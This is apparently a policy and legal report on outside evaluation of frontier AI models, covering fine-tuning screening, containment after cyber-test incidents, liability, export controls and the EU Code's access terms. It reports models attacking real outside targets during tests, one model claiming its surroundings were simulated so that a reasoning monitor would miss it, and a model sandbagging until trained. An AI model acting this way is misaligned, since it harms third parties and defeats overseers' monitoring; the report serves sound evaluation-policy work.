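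| Tools available to the auditing agent | Harmful jobs detected, no false alarms (per cent) | Harmful jobs detected, 1 per cent false alarms (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models only | 0 | 1.4 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 |
| Questions, training data and tests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 |

The training data was the most useful source of evidence. The agent could often use it to work out how an attacker would question the finished model, whereas many harmful models looked fairly safe when tested with general questions. A provider that promised not to look at an evaluator's training data would therefore lose most of the benefit of screening.

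In practice, false alarms could outnumber real detections by a wide margin. If $\pi$ is the share of jobs that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged jobs that are harmful is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

If 10 of every 10,000 jobs were harmful, the agent, at the best reported detection rate, would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be harmful. A provider could have people review the flagged jobs but would still miss more than four in ten attacks.

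Evaluators' fine-tuning jobs are also hard to screen because they may be harmful by design. If AISI or METR trained a model to stop refusing, a good screening system should flag it. The developer would then have to rely on knowing who sent the job and what they had agreed to test. Screening could still help the developer notice if an evaluator approved for cybersecurity started training the model on biological weapons, or if someone else was using the evaluator's account.

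Safeguards can also interfere with screening. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material.

### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, but has since resumed both. It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to conditions that it says it also follows internally. By default, these tests should run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the evaluator should check the isolation before each evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator will first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

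Evaluators also have to confirm that each task can be solved, since agents often look for other ways forward when a target is offline. The instructions should state what the agent may attack and which networks it may use. Anthropic wants these limits written as orders, such as telling a model not to use the internet, rather than as claims that it has no access. AISI's later test of Astra supports this advice, since the model almost stopped attacking outside targets once the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

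The remaining condition is live monitoring that can alert a person and end the test. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the run as having no real consequences. Evaluators therefore need to watch network traffic as well as what the model writes.

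These conditions are likely to make tests slower and less realistic, and they can't rule out another unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models found. But they address the causes of the other incidents and still let evaluators test a model with its classifiers off. AISI adopted similar measures. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber ranges, and now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

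OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check what its models had done at Hugging Face, and asked METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. It also continued to provide AISI with models that had their cyber safeguards disabled, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

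Some of Anthropic's partners also have access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and in August the company was still developing similar practices for them. A developer that accepts this risk for its partners has a weaker case for refusing access to an evaluator who works in a sealed and monitored environment.

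## Legal liability and export controls for those who hold such models

A sealed and monitored test environment makes harm less likely, but evaluators and developers still need to know who would be liable if a model without safeguards attacked someone. Developers that work with foreign evaluators also have to consider export controls, because under American law, giving a foreigner access to technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country.

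### When an agent attacks a stranger

If an evaluator's agent breaks into a real company's server, nobody can prosecute the model, so the police would look at what the people involved knew and intended. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is a crime only if the person intends to access a program or data and knows they have no right to. Evaluators who honestly believe the target is simulated don't know that the access is unauthorised, but their defence is much weaker if they see that the target is real and let the agent continue. The American equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also requires intentional access.

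These requirements are settled law, but it's less clear how they apply to someone who starts an agent without knowing what it will do. An evaluator who knowingly gives an agent internet access, as AISI did, takes a risk that it will attack outsiders. Taking that risk isn't the same as intending the attack, so a conviction seems unlikely unless there is evidence of something worse than carelessness.

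The developer could also commit a crime by supplying the model. The British Act forbids supplying a program if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for computer crime. A developer that lends a helpful-only model to a reputable evaluator for a sealed test would not normally believe this. It might believe this if it had ignored warnings that the evaluator was attacking real companies.

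The victim is more likely to sue for negligence. It would have to show that the evaluator or developer owed it a duty to take reasonable care, breached that duty, and caused its loss. The evaluator is the obvious defendant if it controlled the network, wrote the instructions and could have stopped the run. The victim could also argue that the developer switched off the classifiers for a team it had not checked, or failed to mention that the model had attacked outsiders in earlier tests. A court could hold both liable for the same loss.

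How the general rules of negligence apply to AI agents is largely untested. What counts as reasonable care has probably changed since the incidents of summer 2026. Several developers have disclosed that agents attacked strangers during tests, and Anthropic has published conditions for preventing such attacks, so it is now much harder for an evaluator to argue that nobody expected one. A court might also consider the security principles that Hurel and colleagues recommend, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on time.

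Even a victim with a good case might recover little. English courts usually don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as lost sales while a website is down, unless the parties had a special relationship. Many American states have similar limits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims to sue but rules out claims for negligent software design, an exclusion that protects developers more than evaluators.

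### Terms of service, indemnities and insurance

An evaluator with an ordinary account also has to follow the developer's terms of service. If it doesn't, the developer can close the account and may be able to sue for breach of contract. A breach isn't automatically a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people allowed to obtain information from a computer don't exceed their authorised access merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose.

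The developer and the evaluator would normally negotiate a separate contract for an unmitigated model. It can include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. But an indemnity from the evaluator protects the developer only up to the amount the evaluator can pay. If a victim wins £5 million from the developer and the evaluator has £1 million in savings and £2 million of insurance, the developer still loses £2 million. A small non-profit that signs an unlimited indemnity therefore risks bankruptcy without fully protecting the developer.

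The indemnity also doesn't stop the victim from suing either company, and it can't protect anyone from prosecution. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and a policy written to cover attacks on the evaluator may not cover an attack by the evaluator's own agent. An evaluator should ask its insurer about both gaps before the test begins.

A fairer contract would make each side responsible for what it controls. The evaluator would pay for failures in its network, and the developer would pay if it hid model behaviour it knew about. This would not prevent every dispute. In Anthropic's exercises with Irregular, for example, the contract would have needed to specify which company had to check that the network was closed.

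### What a safe harbour would protect

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI developers voluntarily make two commitments to researchers who work in good faith and in the public interest. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would protect these researchers from some legal liability for their work, as long as they followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would not close their accounts for doing this research.

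The main difficulty is deciding who acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object to leaving this decision to the company alone, as they say Meta and Anthropic did at the time. A company with that discretion could withdraw its protection from any researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

There is little evidence that companies have adopted the full proposal. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop that October were still calling for such protections. Security researchers were already better protected. One speaker said that programmes run by HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding software flaws, had reduced participants' legal risks. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research. Another speaker, Harley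 Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, warned that existing protections cover security testing and need to extend explicitly to other AI risks, including bias and harmful outputs. A researcher who tests whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen could therefore be unprotected.

The proposal would help researchers who test public products, but it would not give them a model without safeguards. Its two commitments limit what a company can do to a researcher who already has access, but they don't require the company to supply a version it doesn't sell. A company that did supply one could extend the same promises to the evaluator by contract, but it couldn't waive the legal rights of a stranger whose server the agent attacked.

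### Exporting weights and exporting access

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main export rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. If someone in London releases controlled American technology to a colleague from a third country, that counts as a re-export to the colleague's country. These principles are settled, but they apply only to controlled technology, and the rules for AI models have changed repeatedly.

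In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced an export control on the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for allies such as the United Kingdom. An American developer could have sent weights to a British evaluator without applying for a licence if the evaluator stored them securely enough. The control didn't cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

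Fine-tuning counted towards the threshold, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, but an evaluator's training would rarely have mattered. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on 100 million tokens would therefore take

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{8} = 6 \times 10^{20}$$

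operations, or six millionths of the threshold.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although its obligations no longer worked in practice. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on weights.

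BIS therefore no longer has a control specifically for closed weights. Other export rules still apply, including restrictions on supplying military-intelligence users in China and Russia. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China. That requirement covers the supply of chips rather than access to a model, so it shouldn't affect an independent British evaluator using an American developer's servers.

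An evaluator who works through an interface never receives the weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS advised that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Under that advice, fine-tuning through an interface would not be an export unless the model's answers contained controlled information. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doubted it already had that power.

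### The letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, after reports that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

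The department based the letter partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on the risk that military-intelligence services would obtain the models. Mayer Brown's lawyers say the letter is novel both in controlling a model and in treating interface access as an export. They also find no precedent for using rules aimed at countries such as China and Russia to require licences for foreigners of every nationality. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

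A further letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Just Security reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* says that Fable 5 returned on 1 July while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so at least one foreign evaluator had access, though this doesn't show whether it needed special permission.

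The department acted because the safeguards on a public model might fail, so a future letter could easily cover a helpful-only version too. But complying would be much easier for a small group of evaluators than for the public. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Bombach says companies need to consider whether to check the nationality of their AI users. Anthropic could keep a list of the ten people testing a model, even though it couldn't check all its customers in 90 minutes.

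### Answers that are themselves controlled

Even when export controls don't cover a model, its answers may contain controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of public models from four leading American developers. The institute worked with a specialist in arms-export rules and asked plain questions about several kinds of military equipment, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that the testers thought was probably controlled in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

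The article argues that the developer of a closed model is probably the exporter, because it decides who gets access. Civil penalties for export violations don't depend on intent, so a developer might be liable even if a user tricked the model. This is the article's opinion, and it notes that the agencies have issued no authoritative guidance. Evaluators face a problem because a good test of weapons knowledge tries to get the answers that may be illegal to share.

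Nuclear weapons raise the greatest difficulty. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is restricted unless the government has declassified it, even if someone outside government worked it out. It's unclear how far the government can enforce this against private people. In 1979 it obtained a temporary order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before an appeal court ruled. A private evaluator would take a serious risk by asking a model without safeguards for a bomb design, which is another reason to leave such tests to government staff with clearances.

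American export rules restrict biology less because they generally exclude published information, and much of the relevant information is public. But the exclusion wouldn't cover new instructions that a model puts together from published facts, or test questions based on unpublished laboratory protocols, like those OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Most of those questions, though, would concern harmless organisms that aren't subject to export controls. The rules can also restrict the data an evaluator uses for fine-tuning. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that training data drawn from controlled military systems may count as controlled technical data.

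British evaluators also need to consider the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A contracted safety test should be a strong excuse, but the evaluator would be wise to record who approved the test and who can read the results.

### A British evaluator with three employees

Suppose an independent company in London fine-tunes a helpful-only American model to test how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer trains and runs the model on its own servers in the United States. The evaluator's three employees are British, French and Chinese citizens, and none has a second nationality or permanent residence elsewhere.

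| Question | Likely answer | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer export the weights? | No, because they stay on its servers | Settled |
| Does access through the interface need a licence? | Not normally, unless the government sends the developer another letter | BIS's older advice supports this, but the June letter conflicts with it |
| Could the developer send the evaluator the weights instead? | Probably, if no other restriction applies | The 2025 control is gone; how the general rules apply to weights is partly lawyers' opinion |
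| Is a controlled answer an export when the British employee reads it? | Yes, to the United Kingdom, though it may not need a licence | The rule for controlled technology is settled; applying it to a model's answers is lawyers' opinion |
| Can the French and Chinese employees read the same answer? | The French employee may be able to without a licence; the Chinese employee would probably need one | The nationality rule is settled; the result depends on what the answer contains |
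| Who exported the answer? | Probably the developer; the evaluator may also be responsible if it passes the answer on to staff | Lawyers' opinion for the developer, and an inference from the re-export rule for the evaluator |

The Chinese employee would face the most difficulty if the model might produce information covered by the stricter American rules on arms. Just Security reports that US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals under those rules, and that companies may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests. But British equality law forbids discrimination based on nationality in most circumstances, so the evaluator can't simply exclude its Chinese employee from all testing, and would need legal advice even on a narrow restriction.

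Just Security recommends adapting the plans that other industries use to control access to sensitive technology. The adapted plans would match background checks to each person's access, with the strictest checks for people who can move weights or disable safeguards. US arms rules already provide for checks on a person's contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties, rather than relying on nationality alone. An evaluator could do something similar and show dangerous answers only to the employees who need to see them.

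Just Security also recommends that developers log all staff prompts to internal models and all the outputs. If a developer logged an outside evaluator's use the same way, it would see the evaluator's test questions and could train later models to pass the tests. The two sides could instead agree that the evaluator keeps the full logs and gives the developer access only when there is evidence of a violation. But a developer that might be liable for every output containing export-controlled information has good reason to want the logs itself.

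## The EU Code of Practice and its access clause

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree not to keep such logs without the evaluator's permission. This promise is in Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, under which developers should also give evaluators enough time and computing power, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The appendix is less clear about whether evaluators should get fine-tuning access.

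### What a developer signs up to

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and assess and reduce their risks.

The Code describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter and a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They had assumed the chapter's rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

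Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act in other ways. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out when the first draft of the Code appeared that the Act doesn't require outside testing. A developer that doesn't sign therefore has no clear duty to let outsiders test a model before release. Even if a developer signs, the Code doesn't give evaluators a right of access that they could enforce themselves.

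### What counts as adequate access

Appendix 3.4 covers everyone who evaluates a model for the developer, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent outside evaluators, subject to a security provision elsewhere in the chapter. Evaluators should receive "adequate access to the model", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces or other technical details. This access also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Developers should also share information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, where the risk and the test method call for it.

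The clause is much more specific than NIST's public description of CAISI's agreements, but it leaves developers a lot of discretion. "As appropriate" seems to apply to the whole list. Developers also have to consider the security risks of deeper access, so a company worried about theft can argue that less access is adequate.

"If it exists" means that developers don't have to create a helpful-only version just to give evaluators access. If a developer has never trained one, the version with the fewest safeguards might be the ordinary model with its classifiers off, which would still refuse some requests. But Appendix 3.2 requires developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. If those attackers could easily remove the refusals, a test that leaves the refusals in place doesn't meet this requirement. The developer may then have to make a helpful-only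 version or let someone else remove the refusals.

### Does it include fine-tuning?

Appendix 3.4 doesn't include fine-tuning in its list of types of access, but two other parts of Appendix 3 mention it. Appendix 3.2 gives it as an example of how to draw out a model's abilities, along with prompting, tools and extra computing power. Appendix 3.3 gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of how to test whether safeguards hold.

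One argument for including fine-tuning anyway is that access must be adequate for evaluations that meet the standards of Appendix 3, including minimising the risk that a model hides its abilities. In AISI's auditing game, the evaluators could only tell that Cedar was sandbagging once they were allowed to train it. The list in Appendix 3.4 also begins with "including", so it isn't meant to be complete. It would be odd to give evaluators gradients, which reveal a lot about a model's inner workings, but refuse them a fine-tuning interface that reveals much less. The chapter's introduction also supports this reading, since signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

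However, the drafters clearly had fine-tuning in mind and still left it off the access list. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, grouped fine-tuning, logits and helpful-only models together as ways to draw out a model's abilities. The final version puts logits and helpful-only models on the access list but mentions fine-tuning only as a technique. The omission looks deliberate, although the drafters may have thought of fine-tuning as something evaluators do rather than something they receive.

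A developer could also point out that Appendix 3.2 doesn't specify who has to do the fine-tuning, so its own staff could train the model and let outsiders test the result.

The broader reading is strongest when the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning, because Appendix 3.2 requires tests to match what attackers can do. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, recommends fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. A developer that does not release the weights or offer fine-tuning has a better case for doing the training itself, but outsiders would then have to trust that it tried hard enough, as METR had to trust OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.

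The Commission's AI Office could settle whether "adequate" access includes fine-tuning, because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance. An evaluator who needs fine-tuning would still be wise to have it written into the contract.

### Time, computing power and test logs

Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a suitable period for most risks and test methods. Having four weeks makes a big difference for long tests such as AISI's Zero Energy range, where GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. An evaluator running attempts one after another, day and night, could finish about 15 runs of that length in four weeks but only three in one week. Three failed runs would be too few to rule out a dangerous ability.

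A longer test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators tested. The evaluators could repeat a few tests on the final version, but they would need access to it before release.

The computing budget must allow for long runs, several runs at once and repeats. Developers should also provide engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code doesn't set an amount for the budget, but it requires developers to provide outside evaluators with these resources, which suggests that the developer should pay. Free credit for only three runs would be hard to call adequate for a test whose results vary a lot from run to run.

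The rule on logs is stricter. A developer must not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluator's inputs or outputs without "express permission". This should stop the developer from training later models on the test questions.

The rule also makes security harder, because it could stop developers from monitoring evaluators' accounts or screening their fine-tuning data, which could count as an evaluator input. The evaluator could solve this by permitting automated security checks but forbidding the developer to train on the data. It could also let a person read the logs after an alarm, provided the developer deletes them after an agreed period.

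### When a developer can do without outsiders

A developer doesn't need an outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also have no reason to expect the risk to arise in a materially different way, and know of no other difference that would materially increase it.

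The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know the model in detail, which normally rules out a competitor's closed model. A model released before that date can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

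This exemption makes sense for minor updates and smaller models. New flagship models will seldom qualify because they usually score higher than earlier ones, but developers may disregard a small increase in ability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. The text seems to allow an exempted model to become the reference for the next one, so several small increases could add up to a large one. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged a similar weakness when they compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models.

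The exemption also depends on the benchmark scores being accurate. If a new model hides some of its abilities, it may appear no more dangerous than the old one, and the developer can skip the outside test that might have found the mistake. The Code reduces this risk by requiring the benchmarks to meet its own evaluation standards and the developer to leave a wide safety margin.

The other exemption applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint one, it must consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

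To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and suitable security. They must also agree to protect any confidential business information they need to see. Few organisations meet all these conditions, so a developer could make a genuine effort to find an evaluator and fail. But it could also offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, such as unlimited liability. Appendix 3.5 doesn't specify whether a developer that did this would count as having failed to find an evaluator.

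### How the wording changed

Before the final version, the Commission published three drafts, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The first already included a commitment to give evaluators enough time, model access and computing power. The second was much more detailed, and the final text weakened some of its terms and made others more precise.

| Subject | Second draft | Final Appendix 3 |
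|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | Developers work towards giving more evaluators grey- and white-box access | Activations, gradients, logits and reasoning traces, "as appropriate" |
| Helpful-only model | An example of how to draw out abilities | On the access list, if one exists |
| Time | "Enough time" | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| Effort on the most severe risks | A target of 75 per cent of the engineering hours spent on the largest internal non-safety project | State-of-the-art methods, with no percentage |
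| Evaluators' test data | Developers don't retain experiments | No storage or analysis without permission |
| Publishing and retaliation | Evaluators can report results independently, and developers guarantee not to retaliate | Not mentioned |

The drafters received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies objected most strongly to compulsory outside testing. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that the second draft had revived an idea EU lawmakers had already rejected. An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that compulsory assessments could expose companies' intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

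Another paper in the register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving outside evaluators enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It argued that these expectations "go far beyond the still-evolving norms" of giving selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality conditions. The paper doesn't name its author, but a Microsoft entry in the same register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, identifies it as a submission by the company's German subsidiary. Microsoft sent it to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

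Microsoft was right that most outside evaluators had much less access than this in early 2025. But its objection makes the draft sound more radical than it was. The draft used "non-restrictive" only for access to models already on the market, and evaluators would have had to follow rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. The requests for time, support and computing were in a separate provision that also covered internal evaluators.

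Microsoft sent the ministry a second paper in April, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional and to replace the third draft's emphasis on white- and grey-box access with a more flexible approach. Microsoft suggested using bug bounties instead, or letting outsiders contribute to the company's own tests. It argued that evaluation methods were immature, that qualified assessors were scarce, and that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing.

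Bug bounties reward people for finding flaws, usually in products they can already use, so they are a poor substitute for testing an unreleased model without safeguards. Outsiders who contribute to a company's own tests might get more access to such a model, but the company would control which tests they ran.

Microsoft got only part of what it wanted. The final text drops the percentage targets for engineering hours and the terms "grey-box" and "white-box", all of which Microsoft had opposed. But outside evaluation is still the default, and the access list includes several of the model internals those terms cover. This part of the Code no longer guarantees evaluators protection from retaliation, though it now gives a specific example of how long a test should last.

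It's hard to tell how much of this resulted from lobbying. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports on an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the process. Some of the changes match Microsoft's requests, but other companies may have asked for the same things, and the drafters may have had their own reasons for making them. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, welcomed the final version as simpler than the early drafts but called its assessment duties very extensive and vaguely worded.

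### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the Code less vague. They say the Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and each level matches one of these standards. Each level includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
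| Model access | Questions and answers, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, control over classifiers | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, sampling controls, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Sampling settings, tool configurations, detailed internal test methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, design of the agent scaffold |
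| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Very large jumps when the release decision depends on the tests |

The levels are useful in negotiations because a request for AL2 clearly includes fine-tuning, while a request for "adequate access" leaves that unclear. They also show that the Code's own list is uneven, since it includes activations and gradients, which belong to AL3, but omits fine-tuning, which belongs to AL2.

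Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code. They include helpful-only versions in it partly because of Measure 3.5, which requires developers to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their reasoning traces, for monitoring after release. They argue that providing these before release would carry similar costs and security risks, so developers probably have to do so then too. This is reasonable, but a developer could reply that the drafters chose firmer wording for monitoring after release than for evaluation before it.

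AL1 may also be too low for a frontier model. The chapter's introduction says appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This suggests AL2, and therefore fine-tuning, for a model that may have dangerous abilities.

A developer could challenge the claim that AL2 is the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues support it with examples of companies offering fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities in 2022 and 2023. Those examples show that companies can provide such access, but not that they currently give it to outside evaluators of their best models before release. The researchers think companies can clearly provide AL2 and doubt that it would create significant security risks. They put white-box access in AL3 because, they say, outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed models.

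If best practice were defined by what companies already do, companies that all gave evaluators very little could call that best practice. The figure of 20 business days avoids this problem because it comes from the Code rather than from company practice. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, roughly a quarter of the time the Code suggests. Both models came out before enforcement began in August 2026, so their evaluations don't show how Anthropic would behave under it. Using public information, Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 days.

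Time also affects how useful the other kinds of access are. A week of AL2 access could be little more useful than AL1, because it would leave hardly any time for fine-tuning. Log-probabilities can make up for some of the lost time, but not the time needed to build a new test.

### The signatories and the Commission's own tests

By 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on access. Meta still has to follow the AI Act, but it has not promised to give outside evaluators the access described in Appendix 3.

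Even without these promises, Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, so an outside evaluator the developer would never have chosen could still get access. The Act also requires the Commission to set detailed rules for these evaluations and for choosing the experts.

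The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to support a request for fine-tuning, or for a helpful-only version the developer already has. It's less clear that the Commission could make a developer train a new version, because its power covers access to the model under investigation.

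The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer that refuses to provide access for an evaluation now risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the cost of the tests, although the Commission would have to set a proportionate fine.

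The AI Office needs a reason to start an evaluation, so the power doesn't create a routine check before every release. The office also needs people who can carry out an evaluation. The experts who led the chapter's drafting praised its early recruits but said it needed many more. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and recommended recruiting the way AISI does, with higher pay and faster hiring.

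OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 show how far one signatory had moved towards the access described in Appendix 3. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version and let AISI test with the cyber classifiers off. This came close to meeting the Code's provisions on safeguards, but AISI ran out of time for some of its planned tests. OpenAI may have arranged these tests for reasons unrelated to the Code, so they are only indirect evidence of its effect. Developers' reports to the AI Office should contain better evidence, but the Act protects their confidential contents, so outsiders may never see the details needed to judge whether an evaluator's access was adequate.

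## American statutes and bills on independent evaluation

No American law gives outside evaluators access terms like those in the EU's Code. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds that only the Illinois law requires independent audits. Those audits will check whether a developer follows the law and its own published policy, which an auditor can mostly do from documents. The main bill before Congress goes further, but it doesn't mention helpful-only models or give evaluators a right to fine-tune.

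### Checking a policy and testing a model

The state laws require a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer largely decides what to promise in the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer kept those promises.

The model in the earlier example can complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses half of all requests. Suppose its developer has committed, in its framework, to run the 100 tasks before release and to add safeguards if the model completes 50. The developer tests the ordinary version, records a score of 30 and releases the model. A compliance auditor who reads the test log correctly finds no violation, because the score is below 50 and the developer never committed to test a version that doesn't refuse, which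 would have scored 60.

An auditor who doubts the log might want to repeat the test, but would need only the version the developer tested. If the developer had promised in the framework to test a helpful-only version, the auditor would have a reason to ask for that version, though the developer could argue that the logs were enough. Testing what the model can do, however, clearly requires a version without safeguards.

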